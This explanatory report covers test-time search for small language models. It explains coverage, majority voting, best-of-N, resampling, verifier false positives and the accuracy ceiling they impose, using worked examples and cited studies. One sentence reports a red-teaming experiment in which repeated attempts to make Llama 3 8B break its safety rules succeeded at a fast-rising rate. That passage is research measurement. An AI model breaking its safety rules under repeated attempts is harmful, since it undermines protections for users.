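# Verifier quality as the limit on test-time search for small language models

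## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Test-time search is a way of getting better answers from a language model by spending more computation when the model answers, with no further training. In the simplest version, a program sends the same problem to the model many times and returns one of the answers. Researchers also call test-time search "test-time scaling" or "inference scaling", though those terms are broader. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that the extra computation can also go into one longer stretch of reasoning before a single answer.

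Search is attractive for small models, meaning those with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because each answer is cheap. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion, so ten to thirty answers from the small model cost about as much as one from the large model.

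An attempt is one complete answer, including its working, and the generator is the model that produces it. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt without access to the correct answer. Coverage, which papers often write as pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Selection is choosing which answer to return. Researchers can measure coverage because they have an answer key, but a system in use has to select an answer without one. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answers, and it is very wide in some experiments.

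### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. In the form that Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give, T divides every score before the softmax. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

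p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73 percent at T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5 and 62 percent at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the top token, so repeated runs give the same text and there is nothing to choose between. Above zero, runs diverge and tend to stay different because each token depends on the earlier ones. One different word near the start can lead the model to a different method. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a high temperature explores more kinds of solution but also produces more attempts that are completely wrong.

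This randomness makes coverage easy to misread. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, note that a model which gives every possible text some non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Random typing would too, so coverage is informative only at a practical number of attempts. Even then, a lucky guess at a numerical answer usually counts as correct.

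### Five attempts at one problem

Suppose we ask a small model for the original price of a coat that costs 60 dollars after a 20 percent discount. The correct answer is 75 dollars, since 20 percent off 75 leaves 60. The model makes the five attempts below, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) gives each a score between 0 and 1. The attempts and scores are made up for illustration.

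| Attempt | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes 20 percent off 60 | 48 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Adds 20 percent to 60 | 72 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Notes that 60 is 80 percent of the old price, then adds 20 | 80 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Notes that 60 is 80 percent of the old price, then divides 60 by 0.8 | 75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Adds 20 percent to 60 | 72 | 0.55 |

Attempt 4 is correct, so the problem counts as covered. Whether the user ever sees 75 depends on the method of selection.

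Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, regardless of the working. Here that is 72, with two votes out of five. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not a majority. The method suits problems whose answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not essays or programs, because two correct ones will rarely match word for word.

Best-of-N draws N attempts, has a verifier score each, and returns the one with the highest score. With these five attempts, it returns 80. Only the order of the scores matters, so if attempts 3 and 4 had swapped ranks, it would have returned 75. A hybrid method called weighted voting adds up the scores of the attempts that gave each answer and returns the answer with the highest total, which here is 72 with 1.13.

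Resampling does not fix the number of attempts, N, in advance. The program draws one attempt at a time, submits it to a verifier that accepts or rejects it, and stops at the first acceptance. For the coat, the verifier can take 20 percent off the proposed old price and check whether the result is 60. It rejects 48, 72 and 80, then accepts 75 on the fourth attempt. A verifier like this one, which never accepts a wrong answer, is called sound. A laxer verifier that only checks whether the old price is higher than 60 would reject 48 but accept 72 on the second attempt, so the program would stop with a wrong answer.

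Tree search uses the verifier before any answer is complete. The model proposes several first steps, the verifier scores them, and the program keeps the most promising few for the model to continue. This repeats until a branch reaches an answer. On the coat problem, the candidates for a first step might be "20 percent of 60 is 12" and "60 is 80 percent of the old price". With a good verifier, the search drops the first and uses the rest of its budget to continue the second, where the verifier must still score dividing by 0.8 above adding 20. A bad verifier can cause the search to permanently discard the only useful branch after a single step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents tree search as a potentially more efficient use of a verifier than best-of-N, provided that the verifier can predict correctness at each intermediate step.

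So the same five attempts yield 72, 80 or 75, and the generator was identical in every case.

### What verifiers rest on

The check in the coat example worked because applying a percentage is easier than undoing one. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call this the asymmetry of verification. Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, and others are the reverse. Types of verifier differ mainly in the evidence they can use to accept an answer.

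A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, the problem is a formal statement and each attempt is a proposed proof of it. An accepted attempt proves the formal statement, but that statement may not capture the question someone meant to ask.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Any test suite is finite, so a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start with 0 as the largest so far and replace it whenever it finds a bigger number. This function passes every test that uses positive numbers but fails on a list of negative ones. A test can also be wrong, which becomes a real concern when a language model writes the tests.

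Voting uses the attempts themselves as the verifier, scoring each answer by how many attempts reach it, so it needs no outside tool or training. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's mistakes are spread across different answers. A natural mistake, such as adding 20 percent to 60, recurs across attempts, so a wrong answer can collect many votes.

Reward models score answers using patterns learned from examples. An outcome reward model scores a whole answer, while a process reward model, or PRM, scores each step, as tree search requires. Training a PRM requires labels for individual steps, and having people write them is slow. Venktesh and colleagues describe a common substitute in which a language model continues from the step a fixed number of times, and the step is labeled correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. Some reward models output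 just a number, and others write a critique before giving a verdict. Both kinds can give a high score to a wrong answer that resembles the right answers in the training data, as happened with attempt 3 above.

When no other verifier is available, the model can judge its own answers. In self-verification, the model is prompted either to say whether one of its answers is correct or to pick the best of several. This requires no setup and can be applied to any kind of question, but the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer may also affect the model's judgement of it.

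Few subjects offer all five options. Bay and Yearick observe that most tasks have no general way to certify an answer, so a system must fall back on votes or learned scores.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive), like the 72 that satisfied the lax check on the coat, or reject a correct one (a false negative). Hand-written rules easily produce false negatives. For example, Venktesh and colleagues point out that a rigid rule may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing.

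In resampling, a false negative makes the program draw again, which takes a little more computation, while a false positive makes it stop and return a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, stress that extra attempts do not help distinguish accepted wrong answers from accepted right ones, which limits the accuracy resampling can reach. They note that resampling would also fail if the verifier rejected every correct solution to a problem, but consider it unclear whether this happens in practice. False negatives also matter more when the number of attempts is fixed, because the program cannot return a correct answer if, say, only one of five attempts is correct and the verifier rejects it.

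A sound checker has no false positives, but it can still have false negatives. For example, a checker that rejected every answer would be sound but useless, and a real proof checker can run out of time on a valid proof.

When a verifier gives scores, its errors depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. If the program accepts any attempt that scores above 0.8, the reward model in the table makes both kinds of error, because the wrong answer, 80, is accepted and the right answer, 75, is rejected. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 admits 75 but still admits 80. Best-of-N doesn't use a threshold. It picks the attempt with the highest score, so it fails when a wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

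### What counts as a small model

The size limit for a small language model is a convention, and papers set it differently. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion parameters. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a typical range of 1 to 12 billion, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, groups together models below about 20 billion. Whether a model fits on a consumer device has become a poor guide to its parameter count. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a phone because compression has cut it from about 54 gigabytes to 3.9.

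Parameter counts also need care because some models have more than one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a model called E2B with 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion in total, and E4B with 4.5 billion out of 8 billion. The same family includes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It activates 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, so it needs the computation of a small model but the memory of a much larger one. At the small end of the range, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presented five open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

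### The hope of 2024 and the claim about verifiers

In 2024 several groups suggested that repeated sampling could make up for a model's small size. Brown and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, could, with enough attempts, outperform a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o on programming contests and Lean proofs. Snell and colleagues found that extra computation at answering time could help a model outperform one about 14 times its size on problems where the smaller model already had some success, but they saw very little benefit on the hardest problems.

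The large models in those comparisons are no longer a demanding standard. Snell and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* cites a 7-billion-parameter model that outperforms GPT-4o without any search, and Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. A 2024 result in which a small model "matches a large one" is therefore weak evidence of how close small models are to the best models of late 2026. It is still useful for comparing a small model's performance with search to its performance in one attempt.

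In those early successes on proofs and programs, a machine could also check the attempts. This motivates the claim that a small model's gains depend more on the verifier than on the amount of sampling. Bay and Yearick make a strong version of this claim, arguing that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than generating one. The obvious reply is that a verifier can only choose from the answers it receives. If the model never produces the right answer, 75, even a perfect verifier returns nothing, and the remedy is a better generator or more attempts.

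Researchers can test this disagreement by changing the verifier on a fixed set of attempts, then separately adding attempts while keeping the verifier the same. If verifier quality is the limit, changing the verifier should affect accuracy more than adding attempts does, at least once there are enough attempts to include correct answers.

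## Producing a correct answer and recognising it

How much a model can gain from extra attempts depends on how fast coverage grows, and for a single problem this follows from a short formula. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The coverage of the problem is therefore

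coverage(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Each new attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction, so that chance falls exponentially. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is fair for repeated runs of one prompt. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of one model on the same problems and found that each problem's success rate varied between sessions by barely more than expected by chance.

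In practice nobody knows p. Researchers usually draw a large number of attempts, N, count the correct ones, C, and work out the chance that a random choice of n from the N would include at least one correct answer:

estimated coverage(n) = 1 − (N − C choose n) / (N choose n)

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them include neither correct one, so the estimated coverage at 5 attempts is 78 percent.

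### Why a benchmark's curve rises slowly

The coverage of a benchmark is the average over its problems, and it grows much more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. If p is 50 percent on half the problems and 0.1 percent on the other half, the average p is about 25 percent, and putting that into the formula predicts 94 percent coverage after ten attempts. The true figure is 50 percent, because ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average p always overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty.

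Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used attempts by Pythia, an older family of open models. On each problem the chance of failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over the benchmark followed a power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ a · n^(−b)

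When coverage is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. So each time the number of attempts doubles, the unsolved share shrinks by the same factor.

The power law in coverage comes from the very hard problems. After n attempts, a model has probably solved the problems where p, its chance of success on a single attempt, is well above 1/n, and probably not those where p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), coverage follows a power law with exponent b. They also prove, under mild conditions, that a power law implies this kind of density.

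In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n + 1). That is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. If a benchmark has more problems with p near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is 4 times as many when b is 0.5 and 16 times as many when b is 0.25.

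An exception supports this explanation. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly tried to make models break their safety rules, Llama 3 8B had no prompts on which almost every attempt failed, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law. The shape of the curve alone would be weaker evidence, since *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives a power law from an assumption about memorisation. The link to difficulty also helps predict coverage. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution of p to the successes in a modest number of attempts, then extrapolates to a much larger number.

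If the model never solves some share of the problems, π₀, coverage levels off at 1 − π₀. A finite experiment cannot distinguish these problems from very hard ones. A model with a 9 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 32 times in a row about one time in twenty. Coverage at a very large number of attempts also does not show how reliably the model solves each problem, because a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts counts the same as one it solves half the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability, for a range of probabilities.

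### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues' 2024 study made coverage curves well known. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct. They used ordinary word problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. They also used two test sets with automatic checkers, MiniF2F-MATH (MATH problems restated in Lean) and CodeContests (programming contest problems with tests).

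Coverage rose on all four benchmarks, and it also rose for much smaller models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. When Brown and colleagues held total computation constant, the 8-billion-parameter Llama covered more problems than the 70-billion one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always covered more on CodeContests.

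A fifth test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in software projects for a model to fix. The generator, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, is not a small model. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time. It solved 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

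Brown and colleagues treated coverage as the success rate on the tasks with checkers, but as Stroebl and colleagues stress, unit tests do not fully justify this.

GSM8K and MATH had no checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three other ways to choose an answer: majority voting, best-of-N with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. The accuracy of all three levelled off at around 100 attempts. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent accuracy.

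It helps to split the accuracy of the returned answers into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × selection rate

The selection rate is the share of covered problems for which the program returns a correct answer. In the MATH experiment, it fell from 49 to 42 percent as coverage rose. The extra 9,900 attempts added correct answers mainly on problems where they are rare, which makes them hardest to pick out. As a result, accuracy rose by 0.9 points while coverage rose by 15.5 points.

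### How large the selection gap is

Bay and Yearick measured the same gap in two public logs of attempts. In the first, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Single attempts were right about 27 percent of the time, and coverage reached 88 percent. Majority voting levelled off at 45 percent by about 64 attempts, because it selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. The second log was Brown and colleagues' data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, where coverage reached 100 percent and majority voting reached 87 percent.

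Those models are old, but the gap persists in newer ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (October 2026) studied tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing code. They collected 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B, then changed only the model that judged them. Each judge scored the record of every attempt, and the program returned the attempt with the highest score.

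On TBLite, the easier of two benchmarks, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 42.0 percent of the time. The success rate was 54.2 percent when Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts and 64.6 percent when GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, judged them. Coverage was 85.0 percent. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate was 21.6 percent for a randomly chosen attempt, 35.8 percent with Qwen3.5-9B as judge and 44.0 percent with GLM-5.2, while coverage was 56.2 percent.

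Using the better judge on the same attempts added 10.4 points on TBLite and 8.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, making a hundred times as many attempts with the same selection method added less than one point. These results are only loosely comparable because the tasks and models differ, and the hundredfold increase started after performance had already levelled off. In Suvarna and colleagues' data, most of the gain on TBLite came within the first 8 attempts, but accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was still rising at 32.

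The table below divides the problems in each experiment into those the program answered correctly, those it answered wrongly despite making at least one correct attempt (the selection gap), and those with no correct attempt. Figures are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Generator and benchmark | Attempts | Selector | One attempt | Returned correctly | Selection gap | Never covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
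| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | Majority vote | 27 | 45 | 43 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | Majority vote | 77 | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | Vote or reward model | 27 | 41 | 57 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 32 | Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 36 | 20 | 44 |

On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B loses about twice as many tasks through bad selection as through never finding a solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it is the other way round. With the same judge and number of attempts, the model is therefore limited mainly by its verifier on TBLite and mainly by its generator on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

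The gap also shrinks when a model gets better at answering in one attempt. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B scores 75.8 percent on MATH500 with one attempt and reaches 93.8 percent coverage with 32. A perfect selector could therefore add at most 18 points, compared with 61 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Selection can fail completely even when the possible gain is modest. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. Eight attempts raised coverage 5.1 to 11.0 points above the accuracy of a single run at temperature zero. The selector took a kind of vote by choosing the most central of the proposed points, and it changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. A correct point far from the main cluster had little chance of being chosen.

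### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the verifier as the main limit goes as follows:

1. Small models often produce a correct answer somewhere among their attempts.
2. A user needs one answer.
3. No selector can return correct answers to more problems than the attempts cover.
4. So the selector decides how much of the distance between single-attempt accuracy and coverage the user actually gets.

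Coverage figures suggest that small models can produce correct answers, but on most mathematics benchmarks those figures include lucky guesses. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) tested how many problems guessing alone could get right, using the same 128 MATH problems as Brown and colleagues. Its baseline ignored the question and listed the most common answers in the benchmark's training set. A list of 1,000 answers contained the right one for 73 percent of the problems, a higher share than any Pythia model reached with 1,000 attempts. The baseline has an advantage because it never repeats an answer, while models often do. Still, Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine. Pythia-160M's 57 percent coverage is therefore weak evidence that it can solve these problems.

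Guessing explains much less of the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model solved 82.9 percent of those problems at least once in 100 attempts, more than the baseline did with 1,000 guesses. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 of its correct GSM8K answers by hand and found 96 valid. On problems it got right in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of the 15 answers checked had valid reasoning, one did not, and the other three came from a problem with a mistake in the answer key. The sample is small and GSM8K is easier than MATH, but most of these rare correct answers were not lucky guesses.

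Hand grading is slow, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an automatic version, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and a second model approves the reasoning. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than the small models this report covers, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many of the model's correct answers failed the stricter test. Wen and colleagues read examples and confirmed that the model often reached the right number through flawed steps.

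The second model is itself a verifier, and apparently a bad one. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues used, approved 92 to 98 percent of the altered solutions, about the same as for the originals. In the same audit, the new measure was 19.7 points below ordinary coverage for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points below it for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, all of them small. Because the judges miss planted errors, the smaller gap doesn't establish that newer small models seldom guess, and the share of lucky guesses in current models remains uncertain.

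Lucky guesses affect selection as well as measurement. If a correct number follows from nonsensical working, a verifier that reads the working has no valid reasoning to recognise, so it cannot close that part of the selection gap. A verifier that tests the number directly, as in the coat example, can still accept it.

A user usually needs one answer, and certainly does when a program acts on the answer without a person checking it. A programmer might accept three candidate repairs and try each in turn, in which case coverage at three attempts is the relevant figure. But the programmer is then doing the verifier's job of recognising which repair is correct.

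A selector cannot beat coverage if it must return one of the attempts unchanged. A system can get past this limit by showing a model its failed attempts, or a checker's error messages, and asking for a new answer. Brown and colleagues generated every attempt separately in their experiment and suggested this kind of feedback as an improvement. Feedback changes the generator's input, so it produces new attempts with their own coverage.

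For a fixed set of attempts, the selector determines the gain almost by definition. Two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 show when a better selector helps and when it can't. On one, which involved the machine-learning tool MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. As a judge, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice was right 3 percent of the time, no better than picking at random. GLM-5.2, given the same 32 attempts, picked the successful one. On the other task, which involved a login system, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, so no judge could have helped. GLM-5.2 solved that task in 26 of its own 32 attempts, which shows that the task was possible and that the small generator was the problem.

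More attempts might eventually produce a correct answer to a task like that, but the number needed rises quickly as p approaches zero. If p is 1 in 10,000, a model needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, and the verifier then has to reject thousands of wrong answers to find it. The generator is the practical limit on such problems, however good the verifier is.

With GLM-5.2 judging its attempts, Qwen3.5-9B's result on TBLite rose to 64.6 percent, but GLM-5.2 solves 72.8 percent of those tasks itself in a single attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the figures are 44.0 percent with GLM-5.2 as judge and 62.3 percent with GLM-5.2 solving the tasks. Anyone who can run GLM-5.2 would therefore get better results by giving it the tasks directly. The experiment does show that the small model produces more correct answers than it can pick out. Using a separate verifier to find them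 is more practical when the verifier takes little compute to run, as a proof checker does.

Training can also close part of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage by raising single-attempt accuracy. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, three rounds of a self-improvement method called SimpleSE raised Gemma 3 4B's single-attempt accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 31.0 to 44.1 percent. Coverage at 32 attempts hardly changed, rising from 78.0 to 78.8 percent. The model began to give answers on the first try that it had previously found only by repeated sampling, which left fewer for a selector to recover.

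## How false positives cap accuracy

When a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra attempts can raise accuracy only up to a limit, which is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability a. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a.

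Resampling returns the first accepted answer. A rejection doesn't change the chances on the next attempt, so the returned answer is correct with probability

ceiling = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. A larger budget makes it more likely that the program returns something, but has no effect on the chance that a returned answer is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limit of N attempts. If s = pt + (1 − p)a is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, the program returns a correct answer with probability

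success(N) = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and one wrong answer in a hundred (a = 1 percent). If p is 5 percent, the ceiling is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 84 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the ceiling is about 9 percent, because in a thousand attempts at this harder problem the verifier accepts about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. The table shows results for the harder problem as the budget grows.

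| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

With ten attempts, the program returns a correct answer almost as often as it would with a perfect verifier. Someone who counted only correct answers in a small trial would therefore see no problem with this verifier. By 1,000 attempts, coverage has risen to 63 percent, but the program has nearly always stopped earlier on a wrong answer.

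### How strict the verifier has to be

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

odds after checking = p / (1 − p) × t / a

To reach 90 percent accuracy, the verifier must accept nine correct answers for every wrong one. If it accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 0.1 percent of the generator's answers are correct (p = 0.1 percent), it can accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers (a = 0.011 percent). At p = 5 percent, it can accept about one in 170. A weaker generator therefore needs a stricter verifier to reach the same accuracy, and the largest allowed value of a falls roughly in proportion to p.

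In the same equation, when p is small, doubling it raises the odds about as much as halving a. The ceiling is therefore a strong argument for improving the verifier rather than adding attempts, but it gives no reason to prefer a better verifier to a better generator.

False negatives also lower the accuracy ceiling if the verifier accepts any wrong answers. With a sound verifier, the false positive rate a is zero, and the ceiling is 100 percent for any true positive rate t above zero. If a is above zero, rejecting half the correct answers halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct, because each correct answer rejected leads to another attempt and another chance to accept a wrong one.

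Bae (2026) found in *Give Up to Get More* that the balance between a and p also matters when many problems share one budget. Bae's program used a related model's past results to move attempts towards problems that seemed solvable. With a reliable verifier, this raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14 to 27 percent. The benefit remained when the verifier rejected 20 percent of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5 percent of wrong ones.

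### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the accuracy ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few human-written tests, and extended versions called HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive. After they removed exercises with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 remained in HumanEval and 321 in MBPP.

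The generators ranged from small models such as Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. Most made 200 attempts at each HumanEval exercise and 50 at each MBPP exercise. Cohere's Command Light made 1,000 at each HumanEval exercise because it often failed to produce any program that passed.

With unlimited attempts, accuracy on an exercise equals the share of passing programs that are correct, so Stroebl and colleagues could estimate the ceiling without running an unlimited search. Weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and the ceiling rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. Exercises with no passing program made the estimate somewhat uncertain, so Stroebl and colleagues bounded it by counting those exercises first as all correct and then as all wrong.

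Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval exercises and 128 of the MBPP ones, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider there. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests of CodeContests and found that test quality was similarly uneven. On most problems no wrong programs passed, but on a few problems many did.

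The mistakes were often ordinary. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Code Llama 7B's program for sorting number words such as "three" and "one" dropped any repeated word. Another program was correct on small inputs but too slow on large ones. Incorrect programs that passed were also less likely to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

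These results give a condition under which a weak model can never catch up with a strong one:

accuracy of the strong model in one attempt > ceiling of the weak model

A weak model's accuracy can approach its ceiling but not exceed it, so if that ceiling is below a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy, no sampling budget is large enough for the weak model to match the stronger one. For example, the generator with p = 5 percent and a ceiling of 84 percent can never match a model that is right 90 percent of the time in one call. On HumanEval+, several of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. This limit is specific to each verifier, because better tests would raise the weak model's ceiling.

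Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weak models produce more false positives because they understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Iyengar's reanalysis of their data seems to contradict this. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs but 31 percent of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability.

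Both findings are right, because "false positive rate" has two meanings here. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the ceiling. Iyengar reports a, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose a weak model has p = 10 percent and a = 1.5 percent, and a strong one has p = 90 percent and a = 31 percent. Their ceilings are then 88 and 97 percent. The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable. A low p is therefore enough to explain the weak models' low ceilings, even though their wrong programs are easier to reject.

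The value of a therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator, so anyone who switches generators has to measure it again.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The ceiling treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one, but in software, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a reward of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty of c, and a missing program zero. They took 200 attempts at each HumanEval exercise, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. With c = 4, the average reward peaked at a limit of five or fewer attempts for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The calculation included no penalty for computation, so the limit was this low only because of the risk of accepting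 wrong programs.

If p and a are known for a problem, a limit of five makes no sense. A returned answer is worth C − c(1 − C) on average, where C is the ceiling. This is positive when C is above c / (1 + c), or 80 percent for c = 4. Above that level the program should continue until the verifier accepts an answer, and below it the program shouldn't start. A limit helps when it's unclear which side of that level a problem falls on, because each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard.

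This also explains why false positives become more common with more attempts, even though each attempt is independent. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58 percent of exercises are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy exercises 87 percent of the time and hard ones 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25 percent of wrong ones. The following figures are calculated from this simplified model.

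| Attempt | Exercises still unanswered | Share of these that are easy | Chance that an accepted program is wrong | Change in reward, c = 1 | Change in reward, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 16% | +0.45 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 42% | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 58% | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 62% | −0.01 | −0.09 |

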